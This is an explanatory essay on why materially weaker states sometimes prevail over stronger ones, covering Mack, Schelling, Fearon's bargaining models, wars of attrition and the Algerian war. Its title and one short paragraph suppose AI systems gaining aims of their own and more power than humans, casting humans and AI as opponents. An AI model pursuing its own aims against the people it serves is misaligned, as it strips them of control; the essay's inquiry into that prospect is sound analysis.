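# Asymmetric resolve: why weak states sometimes prevail over stronger ones, and whether humans could do the same against AI powers

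## The puzzle of weak states winning, and the terms needed to discuss it

Asymmetric resolve is a difference in how much two opponents will endure before giving way. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states and movements with few people, few soldiers and little money have sometimes got what they wanted, in war or diplomacy, from opponents with far more of all three. In its simplest form, the explanation is that the weaker side cared more. Standard examples are the Algerian nationalists who fought France from 1954 to 1962 and the Vietnamese communists who outlasted France and then the United States. Weaker states have also prevailed in milder disputes, as Iceland did against Britain over fishing grounds.

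*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examines wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, and counts the weaker side as the winner in nearly 30 percent of them. Arreguín-Toft accepts that material power alone explains most of the outcomes. But if it decided every dispute, sides this outmatched should almost never win, so the large minority of exceptions needs explaining.

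"Caring more" is a loose phrase, though, and it runs together several things that can vary separately.

### Power, stakes, resolve and leverage

Power here means the material resources (population, armed forces and wealth) that a side could bring to a dispute, whether or not it does. Arreguín-Toft measures it by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces at the start of the war, then halving the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against North Vietnam's 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Even after the halving, the American advantage was roughly fifty to one. The measure is crude (it leaves out wealth and technology, for example), but an analyst can calculate it before the fighting begins and cannot adjust it afterwards to suit the result.

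In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack (1975) took Vietnam as proof that comparing capabilities is a poor way to predict who will prevail. It seems better to define power as material capabilities and look to other factors to explain such outcomes. If power meant the ability to prevail, the winner would be the powerful side by definition, which would remove the puzzle without explaining why materially weaker states sometimes win.

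A party's stakes are how much it would gain or lose by the outcome, measured by its own values, which may seem strange to an outsider. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, as Arreguín-Toft recounts, British leaders reasoned that their empire depended on India, India on the sea route round the Cape, the sea route on Cape Colony, and Cape Colony on denying independence to two tiny republics inland. A world empire thus came to have large stakes in a very small place. A powerful state can therefore have high stakes in a conflict with a weak one, even if its stakes are often low.

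Resolve is how much loss a party is willing to bear before it gives way. American planners based their strategy in Vietnam on the assumption that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South once its casualties reached some level. Such a level may have existed, but Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, concluded in 1967 that reaching it would have meant something close to genocide.

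Arreguín-Toft treats stakes and resolve as interchangeable because, he argues, they always move together in practice. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer distinguishes them. In the abstract of a talk at UC Santa Barbara, he says resolve arises from the interaction between the stakes in a situation and the actor's traits, including patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. Two governments facing an identical loss might therefore hold out for very different lengths of time. One may be more sensitive to the harm done by fighting, and the other to the harm done by backing down, including damage to its reputation. Kertzer's definition is safer to adopt because it leaves open whether the side with more to lose will hold out longer.

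He also stresses that nobody can observe resolve directly or easily work out an opponent's breaking point, according to NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of another of his talks. This makes it tempting to infer from a victory that the victor was more resolved. If an analyst then uses that resolve to explain the victory, the argument is circular.

Leverage is the capacity to change what an opponent chooses by controlling something the opponent wants or fears. It differs from resolve, which is how much a party will put up with, and a party can have great resolve without any leverage. In 1868 the American general Philip Sheridan decided to attack the Cheyennes in their winter camps, when they could not move their animals or villages. The Cheyennes had nearly everything at stake but very little with which to change Sheridan's mind.

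France in Indochina shows the opposite combination. It was far more powerful than the Vietminh, the Vietnamese nationalist movement, and its survival was never in question there. When the Vietminh took the fortified base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, France lost about 3 percent of its forces in Indochina. By Mack's account, that was enough to destroy the French government's political ability to continue the war, even though the United States was paying for most of it.

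### Coercion and brute force

How much the weaker side's resolve matters depends on what the stronger side wants. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or keeps something whatever the opponent chooses, as when an army occupies a port or expels a garrison. A coercer threatens harm, or inflicts some and threatens more, until the opponent chooses to hand the thing over.

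Brute force succeeds when one side's strength exceeds the strength opposing it, whatever the opponent wants or fears. Coercion depends on those wants and fears. Schelling also noticed that opposing strengths can cancel out while pain does not, since two societies can both hurt each other even though at most one of their armies can overpower the other. A side that would lose any direct fight may therefore still be able to bargain with its capacity to hurt.

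Coercion works only if the victim has something to lose, understands what the coercer wants, and believes that complying will bring relief. If he expects to die whatever he does, the threat gives him no reason to comply. Complying must also be less bad for him than the threatened harm. Schelling gives the example of a driver who tries to push through an intersection by threatening a collision. The threat works on other drivers because they value their cars and their limbs, but it fails against a vehicle with nobody in it. A tank doesn't need the threat because it can force its way through.

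Brute force has a different limit. In Schelling's words, it "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." It can remove, confine or kill people, but it cannot make them work, obey a government or stop shooting, because they have to do those things themselves. His example is the hold that police use to make a man walk to jail. The hold hurts, but the pain eases as long as he comes along, so he walks there himself.

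Iraq is a modern example of both kinds of aim. In the University of Georgia's *Power play*, the political scientist Patricia Sullivan classes expelling the Iraqi army from Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003 as brute-force aims, and the United States achieved both fairly quickly. Ending the sectarian violence afterwards and building support for a new government required Iraqis to comply, and those efforts went much worse.

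The weaker side's resolve can therefore affect the outcome in two situations. In the first, the stronger side needs the weaker side to yield, whether by signing, working or ceasing to resist. In the second, the stronger side could take what it wants but would lose lives, money or time doing so, and the weaker side's willingness to keep resisting helps determine how much. If the stronger side needs nothing from the weaker side and can take what it wants with little loss, the weaker side's willingness to suffer makes no difference. Schelling illustrates the boundary with American forces' treatment of the Comanches. Raiding villages to make the Comanches behave was coercion, which a people can refuse to give in to. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, and courage could then only prolong the hunt and increase the American forces' losses.

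The weaker side can seldom use brute force against the stronger one. None of the insurgents Mack studied could have invaded France or the United States. Schelling observes that Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but they could make staying there painful and frightening. A weak party has to coerce, so its success depends on the stronger side's resolve as much as on its own. Schelling read the Algerian war as a contest over which side would first find the pain unendurable. French troops kept trying to turn it back into a contest of strength, where France had the advantage, by disarming or killing the nationalists and shielding their victims.

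### What counts as winning

The weaker side wins when it achieves its main aim, and it usually does so without a military victory. Algeria is again the clearest case. In 1957 French forces under General Jacques Massu destroyed the nationalists' network in the city of Algiers, and the nationalists never regained the military initiative. Yet by 1962 France had granted everything they had demanded at the outset, and some things they had not then thought to demand. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark about such wars: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The Taliban outlasted the American army without destroying it, and the last American soldiers left Kabul at the end of August 2021, after twenty years of war. *Are We at War?*, a chapter on America's wars for limited aims, counts the departure as a defeat.

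A side can win in this sense and still be ruined. The Algerian war harmed Algerians far more than it harmed the French, and a side can achieve its main aim but suffer losses that many of its own people would have refused to accept if asked beforehand. This matters for anyone who wants to treat these cases as a model.

Some wars also have no clear winner. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the Korean War of 1950–53 counts as a loss even though neither Korea conquered the other. This is reasonable if the question is why superior power did not bring victory. But his figure of nearly 30 percent therefore covers every war that the stronger side failed to win, and the share in which the weaker side achieved its main aim is probably somewhat smaller.

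### Why a strong side stops

A strong state may stop fighting because it cannot win, because it is unwilling to make the sacrifices that winning would require, or because a third party stops it. These cases are easy to confuse, so people may wrongly attribute all of them to the weak side's determination.

A state cannot win when no effort within its means would achieve its aim. Air Force commanders thought the American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 was failing because of how they were carrying it out, but McNamara and others concluded that strategic bombing could not work against that country. It seems more common for a particular method to be unable to succeed than for a whole war to be unwinnable. In the Caucasus, Russian armies made no headway for years against the Murids, Muslim mountain peoples who attacked from the beech forests of Chechnya and then retreated into them.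 The Russians eventually cut down the forests and brought up heavy artillery, and by 1859 they had won a war that had looked impossible but only required far more resources.

A state that is unwilling to keep fighting could continue, and might succeed, but its leaders or its public decide that the aim does not justify the sacrifice. Mack includes France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam among these cases. In every war he examined, the outside power mobilised no more than a fraction of the forces it could have raised, because of politics at home. Asymmetric resolve is an explanation of cases like these.

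In the late 1940s, the Dutch were fighting nationalists in Indonesia while relying on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Europe. The United States threatened to cut off that aid unless the Dutch reached a settlement. The Indonesians' resolve mattered because they had to keep fighting until this pressure arrived, but the leverage came from the United States. Mack had a general account of how opposition grows inside the stronger country, but he thought nothing general could be said about outside pressure because it depends so heavily on the circumstances of the time.

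One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the stronger side had cared much more about the outcome. A state that could not win would have fought longer and still failed, while one that was unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to win would have kept fighting and might have won. The Dutch could have continued only by giving up American money, so the outside pressure worked partly as an added cost.

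Strong states tend to stop fighting for a mix of reasons. In Vietnam, the bombing did not break the North, and the American public turned against the war. American leaders had also limited the force they used because they feared bringing in China and starting a third world war. Arreguín-Toft thinks this fear, rather than any lack of interest in South Vietnam, kept the war limited. So even the best-known example of asymmetric resolve involves some of each reason for stopping, and the American withdrawal alone does not show how much each one mattered.

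AI systems might come to have aims of their own and more material power than humans. Whether humans could still get their way, as weak states sometimes do against stronger ones, depends on whether humans would have more to lose and whether the systems would need anything from humans that they could not easily take.

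## How caring more can become bargaining leverage

A weak state usually needs its opponent to agree to a settlement, so the terms it can expect depend largely on how each side would fare if they fought instead. The political scientist James Fearon modeled this relationship in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and much later theory builds on his work.

Fearon began with the puzzle of why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division of the prize they end up with, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In his example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

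### The range of possible settlements

In the general version, the prize has size 1, the strong side wins a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fearon measures each side's cost of war relative to how much that side values the prize, which gives a relative cost of *s* for the strong side and *w* for the weak side. War is then worth *p* − *s* to the strong side, which will refuse any smaller share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *w* to the weak side, which will therefore concede up to *p* + *w* before it prefers to fight. The bargaining range lies between those two limits, and it contains some settlements as long as war costs both sides something.

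The model divides each side's costs of fighting by the value that side places on the prize, so caring more makes the same costs relatively smaller. A thousand deaths therefore count for less with a government that wants the prize badly than with one that hardly wants it. Because each side's costs are compared only with its own stakes, the two sides' values don't have to be measured on a common scale.

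Suppose the strong side has a 90 percent chance of winning a war. The weak side values the prize at 100 and a war would cost it 5, so its relative cost is 0.05 and it would give up as much as 0.95 of the prize to avoid a war. The table shows how the weak side fares against three opponents if the two sides settle at the midpoint of the range of deals both would accept.

| The strong side | Its relative cost of war | Range for its share | What the weak side keeps |
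|---|---|---|---|
| Values the prize at 10; war costs it 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.375 |
| Values the prize at 100; war costs it 6 | 0.06 | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Values the prize at 10; war costs it 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.10 |

The weak side keeps almost four times what its one-in-ten chance of winning would suggest when its opponent cares little and would find war costly. It keeps barely more than that chance would suggest when the opponent cares a lot, and does no better when the opponent cares little but can fight at little cost. An opponent's indifference therefore helps the weak side only if fighting is costly to that opponent. A great power may have hardly any interest in a small island, but if it can seize the island at trivial cost, it has little reason to leave much of it to the inhabitants.

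The weak side's own devotion adds little to its share here. At the midpoint, its share equals its chance of winning plus half the amount by which the strong side's relative cost exceeds its own. Its relative cost is only 0.05, so even if it valued the prize without limit, its share would rise from 0.375 to just 0.40. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the strong side's relative cost of 0.60.

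Splitting the difference is also an assumption. Fearon analyses a harsher procedure in which one state makes a demand and the other can only accept it or fight. If both know everything relevant, the state making the demand gets everything its opponent would rather give up than fight for. A strong side making the demand takes 0.95 in every row of the table, so its indifference doesn't help the weak side. If the weak side could make the demand instead, it would keep 0.70 against the indifferent opponent with a high relative cost of war, but only 0.15 against the one with a low relative cost. So a strong side's high relative cost makes a good settlement possible for the weak side but doesn't guarantee one.

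Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a side that is certain to lose has some bargaining power, because its opponent would still bear the cost of fighting. If the strong side were sure to win but had a relative cost of 0.60, it would prefer any share of the prize above 0.40 to conquest. But a side that is sure to lose, and cares only about the prize and the cost of fighting, would rather surrender everything than go to war. Its bargaining power therefore depends on the opponent believing that it would resist anyway.

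The model also requires that the parties can divide the issue or at least compensate each other for it. Some issues, such as independence or the Spanish throne in 1870, look hard to divide, but Fearon argues that most disputes have several dimensions and that states can pay one another, link issues or even draw lots. He concedes that domestic politics often rules such solutions out.

### Outlasting the opponent

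Fearon's basic model treats war as a single gamble, but many wars between unequal opponents drag on until one side gives up. The war of attrition model fits these better. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) describes it as a game in which two players each choose when to concede. Waiting hurts both players, but at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars.

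Suppose a strong state values the prize at 10 and loses 1 a month by fighting. It can fight for 10 months before its losses exceed the value of the prize. A weak state that values the prize at 100 and loses 8 a month can fight for 12.5 months. It outlasts the strong state by only two and a half months because it values the prize ten times as much but also loses eight times as much each month. In this simple calculation, a side's endurance is the value it places on the prize divided by its monthly losses, so valuing the prize more gives a side no advantage if its losses are greater by an even larger factor.

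The strong state can reverse this result by inflicting greater losses. If heavier bombing or a tighter blockade raises the weak state's losses to 12 a month, its limit falls to a little over eight months and the strong state outlasts it. But escalation usually raises the strong state's losses too. If they rise to 1.5 a month, its limit drops to less than seven months and the weak state outlasts it again. Escalation improves the strong state's position only when it raises the weak state's losses by a larger proportion than the strong state's own.

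In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) distinguishes the ability to bear costs from the ability to impose them. One side's ability to impose costs depends on more than the other side's vulnerability, because inflicting harm also has costs for the side doing it, and these may have little to do with the enemy's defences. For example, President Johnson's government barred its bombers from attacking North Vietnam's irrigation works because it feared drawing China into the Vietnam War, although bombing them could have hurt Hanoi badly.

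In Slantchev's model, two states take turns making offers and can fight whenever one rejects an offer. The assumptions favor peace, because fighting brings no gains, peace is always available, and neither state has secrets. The states can still fight, because one that stopped early might have to accept a much worse settlement. They may keep fighting even though both would have been better off agreeing to the final terms at the start. He concludes that a reduced ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop fighting, separate from military defeat.

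Endurance does not help a weak state that can be conquered quickly. If the strong state can disarm its opponent in four months, it loses 4 to gain a prize worth 10, and the war ends well before the weak state's 12.5-month limit. If conquest would take eleven months, the strong state would lose more than the prize is worth and should not attack. The weak state can therefore gain a lot by slowing conquest, even if it cannot prevent it.

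### Who gives up first when both sides know everything

The limits of 10 and 12.5 months don't predict how long the war would last. A strong state that knew it would give up in month 10 would save money by giving up on the first day. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the side with the lower limit will concede at once.

Game theory doesn't support this conclusion if the game is as simple as described and each side knows the other's values and costs. An equilibrium is a pair of plans where neither side could gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the strong state concedes immediately because it expects the weak state to fight on indefinitely. In another, the weak state concedes immediately because it expects the same of the strong one. Since both outcomes are equilibria, the stakes alone don't determine who wins.

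There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side gives up at random at a constant rate. Each side will randomise only if conceding now and waiting are equally good for it. The strong state loses 1 a month by waiting and gains 10 if the weak state gives up, so the weak state must give up at a rate of 0.10 a month. The weak state loses 8 a month and gains 100 if the strong state gives up, so the strong state must give up at a rate of 0.08 a month. The weak state therefore concedes first with probability 0.10/0.18, or about 56 percent of the time, even though it cares more and could hold out longer.

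If the weak state cared even more and valued the prize at 200, its chance of conceding first would rise to about 71 percent. This is because the strong state would have to concede half as often to keep the weak state indifferent between holding out and conceding. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, finds the same pattern in games with more players, where the player in the weaker position behaves "tougher" and is more likely to win. Every player's expected payoff in that equilibrium is zero, no better than conceding at the outset.

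This is not evidence that real governments with high stakes tend to give up. In the mixed equilibrium, a side's rate of conceding depends only on its opponent's stakes and costs, and it is hard to see why a government would choose its rate to keep an enemy indifferent between fighting on and conceding. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) also shows that the mixed equilibrium disappears when the payoffs during the war vary randomly and the two players get different payoffs for leaving, however small the randomness and the difference. That removes the perverse result, but it doesn't by itself show that the side with lower stakes will leave first.

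The answer is more intuitive in models with private information, where each side knows how much it values the prize but can only estimate its opponent's value. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies two parties that keep escalating until one concedes or an uncontrolled disaster ruins both. The party that concedes gets a safe payoff of 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. Parties that value winning more hold out longer, so the one with the higher value wins unless disaster strikes first.

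A party with more to gain can be willing to persist much longer. Suppose each party's gain from prevailing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. By Sorokin and Winter's formula, a party that would gain 0.5 is willing to accept an accumulated risk of disaster of about 18 percent before giving in, while a party that would gain 0.9 is willing to accept about 75 percent. Raising the stakes for both parties therefore makes a peaceful end less likely and can leave both worse off.

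This result depends on two further assumptions. Sorokin and Winter have to allow a tiny chance that a party will never concede, because otherwise the game again has several equilibria. They also assume that the two parties are identical before each learns its own value, so we can learn little from their main result about a small state facing a large one.

Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, studies players who differ from the start. "Strength" here means how much others believe a player values winning, not military power. Small differences in these beliefs have large effects, and the player believed to care less concedes quickly, or even at once. On this account, a weak state could beat a much more powerful one with hardly any fighting if everyone already believed it cared more. A weak state that in fact cared more, but had a reputation for caring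 less, might concede.

### Getting the opponent to believe it

A weak state gains little, then, from resolve that its opponent doesn't believe in. It can't convince its opponent just by saying how much it cares, because a state that cared much less would say the same. When Fearon adds an opening statement to his model and states can bluff without penalty, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears. When the Russian foreign minister warned in July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, German leaders had already told one another to expect some bluster from St Petersburg.

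A strong side is more willing to gamble that the weak side is bluffing when its own relative cost of fighting is low, because it loses less if the gamble leads to war. In the earlier example, suppose the strong side doesn't know whether its opponent values the prize at 100 or only at 50. It can safely demand 0.95 of the prize, which either type would accept. If it demands everything, an opponent that values the prize at 50 will barely give in, while one that values it at 100 will fight. A strong side with a relative cost of 0.05 should demand everything if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its opponent has the lower value. With a relative cost of 0.60, it should do so only if it thinks that chance is above about 93 percent.

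A signal of resolve is informative only if a less resolved state might be unwilling to send it. A state can spend resources up front, for instance by building weapons or mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to be worse off later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public promise and would face punishment at home for breaking it. Fearon warns that such signals can't remove the risk of war and may even increase it, because running a real risk of war is one of the clearest ways to show resolve.

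A binding pledge can get a weak government a better deal, but only if the share it demands is within the bargaining range. Suppose the pledge commits the government to fight rather than accept less than 0.30 of the prize. An indifferent opponent that would lose a lot in a war will concede 0.30, because it prefers any share above 0.30 for itself to fighting, and this deal leaves it 0.70. An opponent that would lose little in a war insists on at least 0.85. That leaves the government at most 0.15, so the same pledge leads to war.

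Strong governments can also make it harder for themselves to back down. In the war of attrition above, the strong state could fight for only 10 months. Suppose its leaders have promised victory and would lose the equivalent of 4 by breaking that promise. They would then lose 14 in total by conceding, so they can last 14 months. That is longer than the weak state's 12.5, even though the prize is worth no more to them than before.

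Reputation can have a similar effect. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam by a fear that concessions there would invite challenges elsewhere. Such a fear gives the stronger state more at stake, which removes much of the expected difference between the two sides. Fearon suggests that small nations may also fight for reputation. The Finns and the Chechens, in his view, may have fought losing wars partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate, which could have helped them in later disputes.

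Some information is too useful in war to reveal beforehand. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, most European observers expected Russia to win easily, and the Tsar's government refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would have to settle for less. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew much more about both armies, put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could have gained from persuading the Russians of this, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Japan attacked and won. Here the supposedly weaker side had trouble proving its ability, which is separate from its willingness to suffer.

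### Long wars as proof

Uncertainty explains the start of a war more easily than its length. Once fighting begins, each side learns about the other from how it fights and which offers it refuses. In models where each side is unsure only of how much the other minds the war's losses, the two settle almost immediately if they can make offers in quick succession. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures cited in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006).

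*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) shows that long wars can happen when one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Two players fight over a divisible resource until they agree or one collapses. One of them may be strong, meaning unlikely to collapse, and a strong player insists on a large share. Its opponent will grant that share only after a war long enough to show that the player is strong, because a fragile player would otherwise make the same demand. Baliga and Sjöström calculate a minimum for the war's expected length.

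According to an earlier version of *Long Wars* (Sjostrom 2023), the expected war has some minimum length, even when negotiating is effortless, provided that the uninformed side would rather fight to the end than make an opening offer generous enough to satisfy both the strong and the fragile type of opponent. A materially weak movement that is hard to destroy may therefore have to survive years of fighting before its opponent offers it good terms. The fighting shows that the movement can survive, which is different from showing that it cares.

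A modest offer may not reveal whether such a movement is fragile or durable. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers a government facing rebels who may be impossible to eliminate. A fragile group that accepted a modest offer would reveal its weakness, and the government could then offer it less in the next round. Expecting this, the group may refuse, as a durable one would, so the government learns nothing from the refusal. The government may fight instead, since over time fighting separates the rebels it can eliminate from those it can't. This explanation depends both on the rebels hiding whether they can be eliminated and on the government being unable to promise that it won't exploit what it learns.

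### Settlements that shifts in power undo

Two sides that fully agree about each other's power and resolve may still fail to settle, because one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose the weak side keeps 0.375 of the prize against the indifferent opponent whose war would cost 6. A few years later, new weapons reduce that cost to 0.5. Splitting the difference would now leave the weak side only 0.10, even though it cares as much as before. No court or police force can hold the strong side to the earlier terms.

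Fearon shows how the expectation of such a change can cause a war. Suppose a rising state has a 50 percent chance of winning this year and a 90 percent chance from next year on, and each year's share counts for 90 percent as much as the previous year's. The prize is worth 1 a year, so having it for good is worth 10. If the declining state fights now and loses 0.5 in the fighting, its expected gain is 5 minus 0.5, or 4.5. If it waits, the rising state will leave it only 0.05 a year from next year on. Even if the rising state gave it the entire prize this year, the total would be worth only 1.45. Both states would prefer a lasting compromise to war, but the rising state can't credibly promise to stick to one.

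If a side is already so weak that its chance of winning is only one in ten, fighting is worth at most 1 to it. Its opponent can always keep it from fighting by offering a large enough share of this year's prize, however much power the weak side will lose later. The weak side is therefore less likely to start a preventive war than to accept a series of settlements, each worse than the last.

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem. Some disputes are over things that affect future bargaining power, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If a weak state gives up a fortified border to avoid a war, it may face a larger demand the next year with less to defend itself. Powell also treats disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems, because there are still agreements that both sides prefer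 to war, but the sides can't bind themselves to keep them.

A first-strike advantage creates the same difficulty, because whichever side attacks suddenly gains power. Suppose the strong side wins with probability 0.95 if it attacks first and 0.80 if the weak side does, and each side's relative cost of war is 0.05. By Fearon's reasoning, the strong side will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.90 of the prize, and the weak side only if the strong side has at most 0.85. No division satisfies both conditions. If the strong side's relative cost were 0.60 instead, any division that gave it between 0.35 and 0.85 of the prize would keep the peace.

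Powell describes another reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state must pay every year for the forces that deter an opponent, and the total may eventually exceed the expected cost of eliminating the threat. A strong state might tolerate a defiant neighbour for a long time because conquest looks too expensive, then attack because guarding against the neighbour has become even more expensive. The weak side's resolve can contribute to this, since the strong state must guard indefinitely against a neighbour that will never give in.

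Fearon points out that a rising state may avoid a preventive attack by giving away some of the sources of its new power, and he reads the European practice of territorial "compensation" as an example. A weak side that has bargained well might similarly ask for something that keeps a future war damaging for its opponent, such as fortifications or an ally's troops on its soil. Otherwise, its 0.375 would be safe only as long as the strong side expected a war to cost it about 6.

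## Andrew Mack: why the stronger side gives up

Mack argued that the stronger side gives up because its own people turn against each other over the war, usually while its army is still undefeated. Models of bargaining and attrition leave this out because they treat the strong state as a single decision-maker, with one value for the prize and one running total of losses. In a real country, ministers disagree about what the prize is worth, and the people who fight and fund a war are often not the people who want it.

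Mack was trying to explain why industrial powers were failing to hold places like Indochina with large forces, when they had once conquered them quickly with small ones. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men, but after 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 and lost.

Mack asked how the weaker side wins, and he assumed that it avoids defeat. He noted that insurgents must refuse to fight on the enemy's terms and can hide among a friendly population, in a city or in mountains and forests. But he thought survival was the easier half of the problem, and other writers had already studied it at length. His theory therefore applies only to insurgents who have lasted long enough to become a burden on the stronger side, and it doesn't predict which ones will.

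### The argument in steps

Mack didn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The insurgents are too poor and too badly equipped to invade the stronger state. Even if they destroy its forces in the field, it can raise more at home and send them out.
2. The stronger state can invade the insurgents' country, and usually occupies it already. The war is therefore total for the insurgents and limited for the stronger state, which will survive whatever happens.
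3. Occupation gives rival groups among the weaker people a common enemy, which makes them readier to unite and to accept losses. The stronger state faces no threat that would unite it in the same way.
4. A limited war has no automatic priority over a government's other goals. Its supporters have to compete for money, men and political attention with people who want them for something else.
5. If victory doesn't come quickly, the losses mount, and the groups that bear them begin to ask why they are necessary.
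6. The resulting quarrel becomes a cost in its own right, because it takes up time and goodwill that the government needs for other things. Political strength shifts towards those who want to leave.
7. The government loses the political capacity to go on, although it has used only a fraction of its material resources.

Interest asymmetry means that a war is vital to one side and optional for the other. Political vulnerability is how easily a war's burdens lead a public or a ruling group to force its leaders to stop. Mack argues that political vulnerability comes largely from interest asymmetry, because people will put up with rationing, conscription and censorship when an enemy might conquer them but ask more questions when it can't.

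The weakest step in Mack's argument seems to be the inference that a state safe from invasion will care little about winning. Such a state may still have a great deal to lose, such as a colony full of its own citizens or the confidence of its allies. Mack recognised this and held that strong interests discourage withdrawal, but Arreguín-Toft later objected that relative power is a poor guide to relative interest.

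The claim about unity among the insurgents also needs qualifying. Mack thought that a people would unite only if it saw resistance as a realistic alternative to surrender, and he pointed out that most of occupied Europe didn't see it that way until the Nazis began to lose. In Malaya, the insurgents were mainly Chinese, and British rule never united them with the Malays.

### How losses abroad become divisions at home

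The direct costs of a war are the troops killed, the equipment destroyed and the money spent. Mack argued that these matter strategically only when they turn into indirect costs, which are psychological and political. A large country can replace a few thousand soldiers more easily than it can win back public consent.

He described several ways this happens. A growing war may require higher taxes or a draft, tends to cause inflation, and takes money from programs that other groups care about. Soldiers also become less willing to risk their lives when their country's survival doesn't depend on it. By the last years in Vietnam, some senior American officers wanted to leave before the army's morale collapsed.

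Moral criticism grows for a similar reason. The British public showed little outrage at the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, whereas the use of napalm in Vietnam caused widespread protest. Mack thought this was because people question their own side's methods much less when they believe their survival is at stake, not because the British were more callous than the Americans.

In Mack's view, leaders usually concede because their opponents at home have become too strong for them. He rejected the simpler explanations that everybody gradually tires of the war or that leaders come to see that it is wrong. A government may keep insisting that vital interests are at stake, and it may even be right, but the outcome depends on what the war's opponents believe and how much political strength they can gather.

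Growing opposition can shorten the time a strong state is able to keep fighting. In the earlier example, the state could fight for ten months because it valued the prize at 10 and lost 1 a month. Suppose instead that its monthly losses start at 1 and rise by 0.2 each month as opposition grows. Its total losses then exceed the value of the prize during the seventh month, even if the enemy inflicts no more damage than before. These numbers are only illustrative, but a government that plans around its early losses may overestimate how long it can last for the same reason.

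Sending more troops doesn't easily solve the problem. An occupying army that spreads out to control territory leaves each post weak enough for guerrillas to attack. If it concentrates its forces, it leaves the rest of the country open to them. It can avoid this choice only with a much larger army, which adds to the burden at home. If the government withdraws some troops to calm its critics, the shortage on the ground gets worse. Mack took this dilemma from Mao Zedong and from Vo Nguyen Giap, the Vietnamese commander. Because of it, he thought insurgents should try to provoke their opponent into escalating.

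### Algeria

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its uprising in Algeria in November 1954. Algeria was legally part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there. When someone suggested talks a few days later, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, replied that the only negotiation was war.

By Mack's account, the first wave of repression gave the rebels the mass support they had been unable to win themselves. France then offered some of the reforms they had originally asked for, but by that time they were demanding much more. According to Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), France had about 57,000 troops in Algeria when the uprising began and about 400,000 by July 1956. To reach that number, Guy Mollet's Socialist government recalled many reservists and lengthened conscripts' service from 18 months to 27, although his coalition had campaigned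 on peace in Algeria the previous winter.

The call-up made the war a direct concern for French families. The share of people in French polls who named Algeria or North Africa as the country's most important problem rose from 25 percent in December 1955 to 63 percent in April 1956. Merom attributes the rise to mobilisation, which was probably a large part of it, but an election and a very public change of policy by Mollet also came between the two polls. The street protests against the call-up didn't last long.

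General Massu's paratroopers had full powers in Algiers from January 1957. They won the Battle of Algiers, breaking a general strike within a month and the FLN's network within nine. But they also tortured prisoners systematically, and Mack judged that this did much to set off opposition to the war in France, which contributed to the French defeat.

The French did well in the countryside too. By 1958 they had built barriers of electrified wire and minefields along the borders with Tunisia and Morocco, which cut off most of the rebels' arms and recruits. A new commander, General Challe, then cleared one district after another. Merom recounts that by the summer of 1960 the head of the FLN's government in exile was warning his colleagues that the forces inside Algeria could not survive for long without fresh troops, weapons and money. The number of Muslims fighting for France rose from 42,000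 in 1957 to about 200,000 in 1961, several times the number of FLN fighters in the country.

Yet President de Gaulle made it known that France would not impose a solution by force, and a large majority of voters backed him. Part of the army attempted a coup against him. The army's last task in Algeria was to hunt down the OAS, a terrorist organisation of diehard settlers whose cause it had first gone there to defend. Algeria became independent in 1962, less than five years after the FLN had lost the capital.

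The case fits Mack's main claim well, since an army that was winning went home because of politics in France, but it fits some steps in his argument less well. He listed economic costs among the causes of opposition, but French spending in Algeria peaked at 2.8 percent of national income in 1959, and by then the economy was recovering strongly from a crisis the year before. Merom concludes that money didn't force France out. Deaths, conscription and anger at the army's methods seem more likely causes. Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years, while the lowest common estimate for the FLN's dead is 140,000.

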